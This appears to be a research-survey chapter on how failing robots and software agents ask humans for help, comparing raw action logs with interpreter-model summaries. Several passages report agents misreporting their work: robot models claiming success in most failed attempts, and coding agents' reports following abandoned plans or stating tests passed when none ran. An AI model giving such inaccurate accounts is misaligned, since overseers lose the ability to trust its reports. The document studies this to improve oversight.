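The furniture robots could make specific requests because their programmers had listed what a person could do about each failed condition. The Minecraft agent has no such list. In a shared world, it could ask a player for three blocks of stone, which would be enough for this pickaxe but would leave it just as stuck the next time it needed stone. An agent in this position needs a diagnosis, so its request should present the evidence without assuming a cause.

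Models don't necessarily do this. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) showed simulated robot failures to vision-language models and let them ask one question. They analysed two models' questions in detail. Neither model ever asked what went wrong, even after stating that the cause could not be determined. One asked only for confirmation of a cause it suspected. The other did so in 97% of its questions about objects the robot couldn't find and about 60% of its questions about dropped objects. Its remaining questions about dropped objects tried to rule out a cause. The two models hardly ever asked about the cause they were least sure of. The models were small, and a scripted answerer gave the same replies whatever the question, so the experiment doesn't measure how much these habits would matter with a real person.

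An agent should also consider what the expert can't see. In the simulation, the robot dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A simple classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force readings, while the best image classifier was right 55% of the time. When Pathak and Krishna gave six models the readings as ten lines of text, four of them did better than always guessing the most common cause, which none had done from images. A robot that has dropped something should check these readings before asking for help. If it still has to ask, it should probably include them with the photograph, though Pathak and Krishna didn't test whether people can interpret them.

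### Four forms of question

The agent can ask for a diagnosis, a confirmation, a choice or an action. Here are four questions it might ask about the missing stone.

| Form | Example | Cost to the expert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "What should I do differently to find stone?" | Diagnosing the problem and writing an answer | Details the agent needs, if the answer is vague |
| Yes or no | "Should I search to the west?" | One word | Every remedy except the one it names |
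| Choice | "Should I go west, return to the forest, or do none of these?" | Reading and comparing the options | Remedies that aren't listed |
| Physical action | "Please put three blocks of stone next to me." | Stopping other work to do it | The information gap behind the failure |

One way to compare questions is by how much uncertainty they remove. *Entropy* measures uncertainty over a set of possibilities with probabilities p:

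H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A question's value is the entropy before it is asked minus the average entropy after it is answered. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a good question divides the possibilities so that any answer reduces uncertainty. With four equally likely causes, the entropy is 2 bits. A question that lists all four removes all 2 bits, while a yes-or-no question about one of them removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is "no" three times out of four, which leaves three causes.

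Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, use this measure to choose which feature of an object to ask about. If several features are equally informative, their system picks the one people find most memorable, based on a survey of 1,200 people who ranked text and colour high for most objects and size lowest. A typical question is "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

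They compared these questions with two kinds that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote with less guidance. After each answer, the model tried to identify the object.

| Question | Correct object | Average rank for ease of answering (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, memorable feature with its values listed | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| One feature of the model's choice | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Anything the model wanted to ask | 79.4% | 2.67 |

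Brief questions about one feature of the model's choice were easier to answer than unrestricted questions, but they identified fewer objects. The test favoured questions that listed options, because Terashima and colleagues chose scenes where one good question could identify the right object. They also removed any object the model had failed to detect, so the right answer was always available to list.

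The best format also depends on what the expert knows, which may be only a rough idea of where the mugs are. Porfirio and Roberts (2025) had people tell a robot where objects might be by ranking the locations, painting a heat map or using a more precise interface. Ranking was easier and quicker than the precise interface, and painting was the least accurate. So it may be better to ask "Which cupboards should I try first?" than to ask for a single location.

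A list of options can steer the expert towards a wrong diagnosis. The Minecraft agent has walked north, east and south, so a model reading its log might well generate the question "Should I search to the west?" An expert who assumes the agent has good reasons for asking may say yes, when the agent should dig down. Calculating entropy doesn't prevent this, because the calculation includes only the possibilities the agent has thought of.

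There is some indirect evidence for this risk. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes a test in which 100 people watched a slide show of a theft and answered questions about it. When a human interviewer mentioned objects that hadn't been there, the witnesses' recall accuracy fell by 40%. The article recommends robot interviewers to avoid this, so people may be less suggestible when a machine is asking. Remembering a theft is also quite different from diagnosing a failure.

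A "none of these" option lets the expert reject the others, but someone in a hurry may still pick the closest one. It seems safer to ask an open question when the agent has no good evidence for any cause, and to offer options when it knows the possibilities, as with two bowls on a counter. The options in KnowNo's prediction set suit cases where the possibilities are known. If the agent has a guess, it can label it as one. *Phrasing Questions* (2009), which proposes a method without testing it, recommends wording that reveals the belief behind a question and the kind of answer the robot needs.

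If the expert chooses from a list of options, the agent can easily match the answer to something it knows how to do. Pathak and Krishna replaced answers that used the wording of the listed causes with more natural ones, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". One model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while two others did about as well as before. One mistake was to interpret "it skidded out" to mean the object was absent. An agent that asks open questions therefore needs a model that can understand ordinary speech.

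When people write requests themselves, they use more than one form. In *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, Marge and Rudnicky (2015) had people write responses for a robot that had received an ambiguous or impossible instruction. The participants tended to add visual details and volunteer alternative plans.

### What the expert knows and may decide

A clear question is useless if it goes to someone who can't answer it. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, give the agent a written profile of the person under three headings:

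- **Capabilities** are what the person can do, such as making creative judgments or acting in the physical world.
- **Information** is what they know, including their own preferences.
- **Authority** is what they may decide and what they are willing to share.

Their sample profile describes a traveller who can plan a simple trip, is often unsure of her preferences, and leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones herself. A household robot could use the same headings. A child may know where the mugs are and be able to fetch one, but have no authority to let the robot use the oven. The robot should ask the child about the mugs and someone with that authority about the oven.

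Tang and colleagues compared an agent that used profiles with an ordinary assistant, both based on GPT-4o. Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen wrote story outlines. Travel plans made with the profile-based agent scored 87% for accuracy, compared with 73% for those made with the ordinary assistant. Independent readers preferred the stories written with the profile-based agent, and the writers reported about 20% less mental effort when using it. The reduction in effort for travel planning was not significant.

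The study involved no robots. It can't isolate the effect of the profile, because the agent also divided each task into steps, marked the steps that needed a person, and followed detailed instructions on how to talk to that person. The profiles came from questionnaires in which people rated themselves, so an agent that relies on one may ask a confident person about something they don't know.

### From an action log to a request

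The log below is invented, but it is based on Wang and colleagues' stone pickaxe task and their rule of asking after four failures in a row.

| Line | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chop trees | 3 logs |
| 2 | Craft planks | 12 planks |
| 3 | Craft and place a crafting table | Done, 8 planks left |
| 4 | Craft sticks | 4 sticks, 6 planks left |
| 5 | Craft a wooden pickaxe | Done, 2 sticks and 3 planks left |
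| 6 | Walk north to find stone | Time ran out, saw a meadow |
| 7 | Walk east to find stone | Time ran out, saw a river bank |
| 8 | Walk south to find stone | Time ran out, saw a forest |
| 9 | Walk east to find stone | Time ran out, saw a beach |
| 10 | Check the failure count | 4 failures, limit is 3, ask for help |

A request based on this log might read:

> I'm trying to craft a stone pickaxe and need three blocks of stone. I have made a wooden pickaxe and am carrying it, but I can't find any stone. I walked north, east, south and then east again until time ran out. I saw a meadow, a river bank, a forest and a beach, where I am now. What should I do differently to find stone?

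Whether the planner or a second model should write the request is a separate question. The experiments support some parts of it better than others.

| Element | In the request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A stone pickaxe, which needs three blocks of stone | Judgment, since Das and colleagues' participants all knew the robot's task |
| Last success | Made a wooden pickaxe | Experiment, but the separate benefit is uncertain |
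| Failure | Can't find any stone | Part of every explanation Das and colleagues tested, but weak by itself |
| Relevant surroundings | Meadow, river bank, forest, beach | Experiment for stating the cause, judgment for listing observations |
| What the agent tried | Four walks and their directions | Judgment |
| Decision needed | What to do differently | Experiment for requesting a known action, judgment for an open question |

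The request leaves out lines 1 to 4 because a player who reads that the agent has a wooden pickaxe can infer them. It keeps all four walks, although they look repetitive, because an experienced player can tell from the meadow and the beach that the agent searched only on the surface. The agent has no reason to say so itself, since it doesn't know that depth matters. Mentioning the pickaxe also lets the expert reply "dig down" without first asking whether the agent has a tool that can mine stone.

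## Sending the raw log or having a second model interpret it first

An agent that asks for help can give the expert its action log and leave the diagnosis to them, or it can have an interpreter model read the log, question the expert and write the new plan. The stuck Minecraft agent's log has only ten lines, which an experienced player could read in under a minute. Logs are usually longer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed coding sessions in which agents took a median of 59 actions.

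Wang and colleagues tried both approaches with their Minecraft agent, in a system called AHCE (Active Human-Augmented Challenge Engagement). When a second model interpreted the log first, the agent succeeded somewhat more often and the expert spent far less time helping it.

### How the two versions work

Both versions use the same planner, controller and rule for when to ask. In the raw-log version, the software shows the expert the agent's past actions, and the expert writes advice. In the interpreter version, a language model that Wang and colleagues call the Human Feedback Module handles the exchange. It reasons about the problem in a "think" step and writes a question for the expert in a "search" step. The software adds the expert's reply to the model's input as a "result". After another "think" step, the model either asks a follow-up question or writes a complete corrective plan as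 its "answer".

The word "search" is there because the method grew out of models that learn to use a search engine while they reason. Here the expert replaces the search engine. Wang and colleagues call this collaborative reasoning, because the expert supplies the missing knowledge and the model fits it into a plan. People often leave out details or give advice in a form an agent can't follow, so the method doesn't pass the expert's words straight to the planner.

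The exchange below is invented and continues the stone pickaxe example. The agent is on the beach, carrying a wooden pickaxe, two sticks and three planks.

| Step | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Interpreter | The agent can mine stone, because it has a wooden pickaxe. It may be looking in the wrong kind of place. |
| Search | Interpreter | I have a wooden pickaxe but found no stone in a meadow, on a river bank, in a forest or on a beach. Where should I look? |
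| Result | Expert | Just dig down. |
| Think | Interpreter | The agent is on a beach. Digging next to water might be a problem. |
| Search | Interpreter | Can I dig here on the beach, and how deep is the stone? |
| Result | Expert | Not by the water. Go back to the forest and dig steps down. It's only a few blocks. |
| Think | Interpreter | The crafting table is far away. A new one takes four planks and the agent has three, so it needs another log. |
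| Answer | Interpreter | Walk west to the forest. Chop one log and make planks. Dig steps down to the stone and mine three blocks. Craft and place a crafting table. Craft the stone pickaxe. |

Here the interpreter saves the expert from reading the log, asks for more when the reply is too short, and adds a step the expert didn't mention. In the raw-log version, the planner might have received only "just dig down", and the agent might have flooded its hole on the beach or ended up with three blocks of stone and no crafting table. But an expert who had read the log might have given fuller advice, and a good planner could have worked out on its own that it needed a crafting table.

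### Training the interpreter without Minecraft

Wang and colleagues made two interpreters from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. One has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the other has 32 billion. They trained both with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes a group of G complete attempts, including its thoughts and searches, and each attempt earns a reward r. The advantage of attempt i is

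A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

or how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If one attempt out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. Because the group provides its own standard of comparison, GRPO doesn't need the second model that some older methods use to estimate how well an attempt should have gone.

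The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over training questions and groups of attempts, and the sum runs over the group. π_θ is the model in training, and θ is its parameters. The ratio ρ_i is the probability that this model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. Raising ρ_i for a good attempt increases J. The "clip" function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1, so that an extreme change in one update doesn't increase J further. Here ε is a small number such as 0.2, unrelated to KnowNo's failure rate. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, π_ref, with strength β.

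The training questions came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts in sequence. To find out when a composer's home country became independent, for example, the model must first look up the country, then the date. Wang and colleagues chose MuSiQue because it doesn't teach Minecraft. They wanted the interpreter to learn how to use an outside source of knowledge, whether a database or a person, without learning the facts that the expert was supposed to provide. Qwen2.5 may still have learned a good deal about Minecraft in its original training.

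The skill appears to carry over to other questions. *ReSearch* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes to reason with a search engine, using only MuSiQue. The models then outperformed the alternatives on question sets with different structures, and the share of exactly matching answers improved by about 15% on average at both sizes.

Whether it carries over to people is less clear because, unlike a search engine, a person can get tired of questions or reply "just dig down". Wang and colleagues don't describe any reward for asking fewer questions or ones that are easier to answer. The method in *EAPO* is closer to how an agent would use the skill, because during training the model consults outside experts over several turns and learns when and how to do so.

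### The experiment

Wang and colleagues removed two advantages from an existing Minecraft agent, MP5. They deleted its memory of successful plans and replaced its controller, which received the exact coordinates of resources, with one that works only from images. The planner was Qwen-plus. Each trial took place in a newly generated world.

The 15 tasks had three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks, such as making a crafting table, take one to three steps, medium tasks take four or five, and hard tasks take six to nine. Ten people with Minecraft experience served as the experts, and each did one trial of all 15 tasks. Human time was the time between when the expert began reviewing a request and when they submitted their guidance.

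| Version | Medium: success | Medium: human time | Hard: success | Hard: human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Raw log | 86% | 81.0 s | 68% | 310.1 s |
| 7B interpreter | 94% | 57.2 s | 78% | 122.3 s |
| 32B interpreter | 96% | 32.7 s | 82% | 79.4 s |

On easy tasks, every version succeeded every time and never needed the expert.

Most of the gain in success came from having a human help at all. On hard tasks, sending a human the raw log raised the success rate by 58 percentage points, and having the 32B model interpret the log first added 14 more. On medium tasks, the gains were 22 and 10 points. The interpreter had a larger effect on human time. The 32B model cut it by 74% on hard tasks and 60% on medium ones, while the smaller model cut it by 61% and 29%.

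Dividing the expert's time by the gain in success over the unaided agent gives the time spent per additional task completed. For hard tasks, this was about nine minutes with the raw log and less than two with the 32B interpreter.

The agent itself was hardly any faster with an interpreter. On hard tasks, total time minus human time was 1,204 seconds with the raw log, 1,204 with the 7B interpreter and 1,186 with the 32B interpreter. Nearly all the time saved was therefore the expert's. These figures are no evidence that the interpreter's plans were quicker to carry out, although successful and failed trials may differ in ways the averages don't show.

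Wang and colleagues don't report how many times the agent asked for help in each trial, so an average of 310 seconds could mean one long session with the log or several short ones because the early advice didn't work. If it was one long session, the interpreter saves reading, and a better layout would help the raw-log version. If there were several short ones, the interpreter prevents repeated requests, and the raw-log version would benefit from a check on whether the advice was complete.

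### How much weight the numbers can bear

The main text of the paper doesn't give the number of trials at each level. All eight success rates on medium and hard tasks are even percentages, which fits 50 trials per version, or ten players with five tasks each. On that assumption, the agent completed 41 hard tasks with the 32B interpreter and 34 with the raw log. The standard error of the difference is

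√(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.68 × 0.32/50) ≈ 0.085,

so the gap of 0.14 is about 1.6 standard errors. If the two versions were really equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. The gap between the two interpreters is only half a standard error. By contrast, the raw log's advantage over no human is more than seven standard errors. The calculation treats the trials as independent, which they aren't quite, since the same players and tasks recur.

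The order of the versions also matters, and the main text doesn't give it. Fifty trials per version would mean that every player did the same tasks in all three assisted versions, which adds up to nearly nine hours per person at the average times. Players who began with the raw log would have known how this agent tends to fail by the time they used the interpreter, and would have answered faster even if the interpreter itself didn't help. If the interpreter came first, practice would have favoured the raw log, and the true saving would be larger than the measured one. The researchers may have dealt with this by assigning the order at random.

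Wang and colleagues use human time as a measure of mental effort, but the two can differ. Reading a log for two minutes may be less tiring than answering three questions with pauses between them. Someone cooking dinner might also find each follow-up question a new interruption, whereas the raw log requires only one reply unless the advice fails.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured effort separately, using a standard questionnaire that covers factors including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People in their online game tried to carry out robots' requests for help, and they reported less effort on requests they rated as clearer. The researchers warn against treating shorter times as a sign of efficiency, because people who fail early also finish early.

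### Comparisons that would settle the cause

Adding the interpreter changes who reads the log, what the expert has to answer, how many times the expert can reply and who writes the plan, all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped. Testing four other versions would help distinguish their effects.

| Missing version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A model writes one summary, and the expert's reply goes straight to the planner | Whether a better request is enough |
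| The expert reads the raw log, and a model turns the advice into a plan | Whether better use of the answer is enough |
| The interpreter works without a human | Whether the second model already has the missing knowledge |
| The interpreter works without its extra training | Whether the reinforcement learning helps |

There appears to be no published follow-up to AHCE that has run these comparisons, so the best available evidence comes from other agents.

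The raw log may have been hard to read. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people records of coding agents' work and asked them what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. Each person answered half the questions from a plain log and half from a diagram of the same actions, in which they could open individual steps.

| | Plain log | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
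| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

The diagram cut the time by 56% without any model questioning the reader or writing a plan. *AgentGUI* (2026) found a similar result in a smaller test with eight people, whose answers were 93% correct in a new interface and 80% correct in the agent's standard viewer. Neither test measured whether people could get a stuck agent moving again, and coding logs differ greatly from Minecraft logs. Still, a better layout might provide a large part of the interpreter's time saving, and it can't misstate what happened the way a summary can.

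There is less evidence about written summaries. In a 20-person study in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), structured explanations of failed coding runs did better than both the raw records and ordinary explanations by a GPT model. The structured explanations combined a diagram of the run with a description of the failure and suggested fixes. This suggests that a second model's account needs to be organised around what the reader must decide. The closest parallel for robots is the automatically written explanations in Das and colleagues' study, which didn't compare them with a raw log.

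Models can at least word a request well when they know what they need. Ekpo and colleagues had people, and later three language models, write requests for tasks such as connecting two robot parts or fetching an object. Both the people and the models knew the correct action. Only some helpers could see useful information such as the names of parts.

| Who wrote the request | Success with the information | Success without it |
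|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 47.9% |
| Language models | 73.9% | 57.5% |

The researchers collected the two sets of results separately, so the difference between people and models may have another cause. The large gap between informed and uninformed helpers is more useful for designing an interpreter. In the task of connecting parts, requests that gave only technical names worked for 89% of helpers who could see the names and 7% of those who couldn't. Requests that described how the parts looked, without naming them, worked for 86% and 69%, respectively. An interpreter that copies terms from a robot's log, such as the internal name of a joint, could leave the person unable to act on an otherwise correct request.

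### Could the interpreter manage without the expert?

A 32-billion-parameter model may well have known that stone lies underground in Minecraft. If so, some of the interpreter's 14 points on hard tasks came from its own knowledge, and a system could have tried that knowledge first and asked a human less often. This concern has grown as models have improved. A current planner would probably do much better than 10% on hard tasks without help, which would shrink the 58-point gain from having a human. The interpreter would also save less, because the agent would ask less often.

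Current models still have trouble diagnosing failures whose causes they can't see. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 tasks with a simulated robot arm, each containing a hidden trap. In one, the robot has to put a card in a bin, but the card lies flat and is too thin to grip from above, so the robot must first slide it over the edge of a board. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0%.

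A record of earlier failures helped both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 considerably. On tasks that restarted after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time when it kept the full history, compared with 62% when each retry started without it. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%. A capable second model could therefore solve some impasses from the log alone, so it makes sense to let it try before it contacts the expert.

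But a person who knows the cause can still help a great deal. Xie and colleagues restarted fresh agents on tasks with misleading shapes or physical properties. When told the hidden cause, Opus 5.5 recovered in 93% of runs, up from 43%, and GPT-6 Astra in 71%, up from 29%. Knowing the cause gave the agents most of the benefit of being told exactly what to do. The test software supplied the cause, but a bystander could provide a sentence such as "there's a clear lid on that box." A strong agent may not need a detailed plan as well.

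### When the interpreter gets it wrong

An interpreter has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Suppose it concludes from the Minecraft log that there is no stone in the area and asks, "I have searched this area and found no stone. What kind of landscape should I travel to?" An experienced player could correctly answer "mountains", which often have exposed stone. The agent would then walk a long way, even though there was stone underground along the whole route. If the same player had seen the raw log, with its four walks across the surface and a wooden pickaxe, they would probably have told the agent to dig.

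This kind of mistake is hard to catch because the expert answered the question correctly. If the agent eventually finds a mountain, the run counts as a success and nobody learns that the diagnosis was wrong.

Xie and colleagues' robot tests show how a strong model can give a false account despite having the evidence. In one task, the robot had to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Opus 5.5 noticed that the arm kept stopping on its way down, concluded that the cube had reached the floor of the box, and let go. It later reported the cubes as "resting flat and verified" when both lay on the lid. In this and a similar task, models claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by the two leading models, the model had noticed something odd and explained it away.

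A summary written by such a model might not mention the stalled arm at all, although a person who read that the arm had stopped too high several times might guess that something was in the way. Telling the model to be careful helps only a little. Prompting Opus 5.5 to check every condition of the goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

These models were describing their own actions, and a separate interpreter might be more objective. An agent's account of its own work is a poor substitute for the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done in 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable and even useful, since a complete report would be as long as the log. More worryingly, when an agent had departed from its original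 plan, its report tended to follow the plan rather than the actions. Some agents also reported that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run.

But a second model can misread the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check whether the log supported the agents' claims, then coded 99 of the same claims by hand. The model accepted too many claims, judging 67% of them supported when the hand coding found support for only 36%. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, a GPT-4-based system put failures in the right category 82% of the time, so nearly one in five of its explanations would start from the wrong kind of failure.

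The interpreter can also misunderstand the reply, as Pathak and Krishna's models did when people described a dropped object in everyday words. In AHCE the interpreter writes the final plan, so the planner receives any such error as if it were the expert's advice. Showing the expert the plan before the agent acts would catch some of these errors, but it would take a little more of the expert's time.

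An expert can also misread a raw log, especially a long one. With the raw log, the agent still failed on 32% of hard tasks, and the interpreter may have prevented some of those failures by asking about missing details. Wang and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, so we can't tell how many came from poor advice, from a planner that misused good advice or from a controller that couldn't carry it out. For the same reason, we can't use the 18% failure rate on hard tasks with the 32B interpreter to estimate how often it misled anyone.

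### A summary with the log attached

The two approaches are compatible. An interpreter can write a short request, point to the lines of the log behind each statement, and leave the whole log open to the expert. For the agent on the beach, the request might read:

> I need stone for a pickaxe. I made a wooden pickaxe (line 5), then walked in four directions without finding any stone (lines 6 to 9). I may be looking in the wrong kind of landscape, but that is a guess. What should I do differently? The full log is below.

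An expert in a hurry can answer from the summary, and one who doubts the guess can check it against four lines. Separating the guess from the facts matters because the guess is most likely to be wrong. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted the agent's summaries and wanted accounts based on actions they could see for themselves.

The robot tests also provide some support for factual records. Xie and colleagues tried several sets of additional instructions and tools with one model. One set required the robot to log only what had happened, even when the cause was unknown, and to change something specific about its approach on every retry. Success within three attempts rose from 75% to 84%, but the effect of the factual log alone is uncertain. The share of false claims of success also rose, from 22% to 28%.

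*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which participants judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. They found the full log tiresome and missed small but important errors. The second study tested three kinds of summary, with the full log still available. Participants caught 65% of wrong answers with the most effective summary, a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% with the least effective, a flowchart of the agent's steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries, but the participants' explanations support it. Several had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

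An interpreter's summary could have the same effect. A reader may accept "I walked in four directions and found no stone" as a thorough search. If the summary also listed the underlying assumption, that stone should be visible on the surface, the reader could correct it. But the interpreter has to identify the assumption before it can list it.

Participants wanted an overview from which they could go into detail, but even with the most effective summary they consulted the full record only eight times in about 35 tasks. Only half of them used the text record in that study. In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the text record on the same screen as the summary and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passage. All 12 participants used the record at some point. People may therefore leave a log unread if they have to click a button to open it, even when they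 need it most.

The linked version still didn't make people much better at judging the agent's work.

| | Record with a final summary | Linked requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one. The researchers had written the requirements and assumptions by hand, following the agent's account even where it was mistaken, so the display could show a green tick beside a requirement the agent had failed to meet. An interpreter that relies on the agent's reasoning would produce the same misleading ticks.

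An expert advising a stuck agent already knows that something has gone wrong and has less reason to trust the agent's account than someone checking an answer. The result is still a reason for the interpreter not to link only to evidence that supports its conclusion. If it suggests that the region may have no stone, it should also link to the line showing that the agent has a pickaxe and has never used it to dig.

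## Turning the answer into action

An expert's advice is useful only if the planner or the controller can act on it. In Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent, the Query Execution Module passes the interpreter's corrective plan to whichever of the two needs it.

### Two routes from words to behaviour

To fill a gap in the planner's knowledge, the software adds the advice to the planner's system prompt, the instructions that a language model receives with every request. With "use a wooden pickaxe for stone" in its prompt, the planner can add a step to make a pickaxe before mining. The model doesn't change, so the knowledge lasts only as long as the line stays in the prompt.

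To free a stuck controller, the software searches the advice for phrases such as "get out of the desert." When it finds one, it adds a fixed movement routine to the plan, such as walking forward for ten seconds. The routine needs no map or coordinates.

| Impasse | Advice in the planner's prompt | Fixed movement routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mining stone by hand | Supplies the missing rule | No use |
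| Looking for stone on the surface | Works if the controller can dig when told to | Works only if someone has written a digging routine |
| Looking for wood in a desert | May produce the sub-task "leave the desert", which the controller may not manage | Moves the agent, perhaps far enough |

Matching phrases to routines is fragile. Walking forward for ten seconds moves a Minecraft agent about 43 blocks in whatever direction it is facing, and a desert can be hundreds of blocks wide. "There's a forest behind you" is better advice than "get out of the desert", but it may match no phrase, and walking forward would take the agent away from the forest. "Don't get out of the desert yet" could trigger the routine because it contains the right phrase, even though it means the opposite. Wang and colleagues report success only for the whole system, so we can't tell how often the routine ran or whether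 it helped.

A language model can do the matching more flexibly. In *InteLiPlan*, Ly, Lu and Havoutis (2024) trained a small planner on 300 text examples to turn a person's guidance into skills the robot already has, such as go, pick, open and search. If the person replies that the object is in the cupboard, the planner outputs an action to open the cupboard. In tests with unfamiliar wording and objects, the planner had to explain a failure and then use the guidance to recover. It succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 36% for the same model given examples in its prompt instead of training. The planner still can't follow advice that requires a skill the robot lacks.

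### Checking the answer first

Suppose a robot looking for a clean mug has opened the cupboard to the left of the sink and found only plates. It asks where the mugs are, and the person replies, "In the cupboard left of the sink."

The person may be wrong because someone else has moved the mugs. Their answer may be incomplete if they meant left as seen from the table, or the robot's camera may have missed a mug behind the plates. The robot can't tell which of these is true, but it has enough information not to just open the same cupboard again.

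| Check | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Compare the answer with its observations | Finds in its log that this cupboard held only plates |
| Test the preconditions | Confirms that it can reach the cupboard and that its gripper is empty |
| Restate the plan | "I found only plates there, but I can see mugs on the drying rack. Should I take one of those?" |
| Stop if no option fits | Reports that it has no mug if the person rejects the rack and has no other idea |

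The wording of the restated plan follows a pattern that *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) recommends: "I cannot find X, but I can see Y". This wording gives the person the conflicting evidence and a concrete alternative to confirm.

Ly and colleagues' robot runs the first two checks both before and after it receives guidance. It tests whether the object is in view and within reach, and verifies each action before carrying it out. If a check fails, it reports the new problem and asks again. In one experiment, the object was out of sight at first, then out of reach once the robot had found it. Two different robots each produced the right plans in nine out of ten such trials.

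Precondition checks also help when no person is involved. HELPER, the household agent in *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2023), checks, for example, that it is holding a knife before slicing. Without these checks, its success rate fell from 13.7% to 11.6%. HELPER's programmers had to list the preconditions in advance, whereas Farag and colleagues' agent uses a language model to work out what is missing. Neither method can catch a precondition that is absent from both the list and the model's knowledge.

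The person must be able to stop the task too. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), which extends KnowNo's approach to teams of robots, the user either picks a feasible action from the prediction set or halts the operation.

### How far to trust the expert

Many systems, including KnowNo, assume the expert is right. Wang and colleagues' interpreter can ask for missing details but has no separate step to check whether the advice is true.

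Pathak and Krishna deliberately made their simulated expert imperfect. It named the true cause of a failure 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a retry, 3 to a question, and an extra 10 to a wrong repair, because the robot has to undo it and start over. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the expert were always right, the same calculation would give 70%, so a robot that assumes a perfect expert asks too often. The expert's percentages are assumed, not measured from real people. In practice, a helper's reliability varies with what they can see and what they know about the robot, as Ekpo and colleagues' experiment showed.

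After asking for help, the models in Pathak and Krishna's test identified the right cause 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the expert did, and they passed on the expert's errors as well as the expert's knowledge.

Models can often recognise bad advice but follow it anyway. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks, such as choosing a safe download or avoiding a fraudulent sales listing, while another model offered suggestions. Deliberately bad advice lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 20. Yet when the models rated the suggested actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave bad ones an average of −0.47 and good ones 0.54.

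Their remedy is to keep the advice away from the model that chooses the action. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action as v without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The software then updates its trust in the adviser, λ:

λ_new = λ + α|v|(P − λ).

P is the probability that the adviser is helpful, given the rating, and α controls the size of the update. If the recommended action differs from the agent's own choice, the software takes the recommended action when λ exceeds τ, the agent's usual success rate without help.

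This raised success by 36 points when the advice was bad, recovering most of what had been lost to bad advice, but lowered it by 17 points when the advice was good. The formula explains the drop. Robinson and colleagues started with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so trust after one piece of good advice is 0.5 + v²/4. An agent with τ = 0.7 therefore overrides its own choice only if it rates the advice at about 0.9 or higher.

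A stuck agent has the opposite problem. The Minecraft agent completed 10% of hard tasks alone, so τ would be 0.1. Even advice with the worst possible rating leaves λ at 0.25, which is above τ, so the agent would follow it. Raising τ wouldn't help much, because an agent that needs to ask about stone is a poor judge of advice about stone. The agent can more reliably check facts it has observed, such as whether there is water next to where it is about to dig.

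### Handing control back

Once the advice is in the plan, the agent goes back to working on its own. LoopRoute enforces this by limiting each takeover to two actions. Wang and colleagues' agent returns to normal operation after carrying out the plan, but they don't specify in the main text of their paper what happens to the failure counter, which is at four when the agent asks for help.

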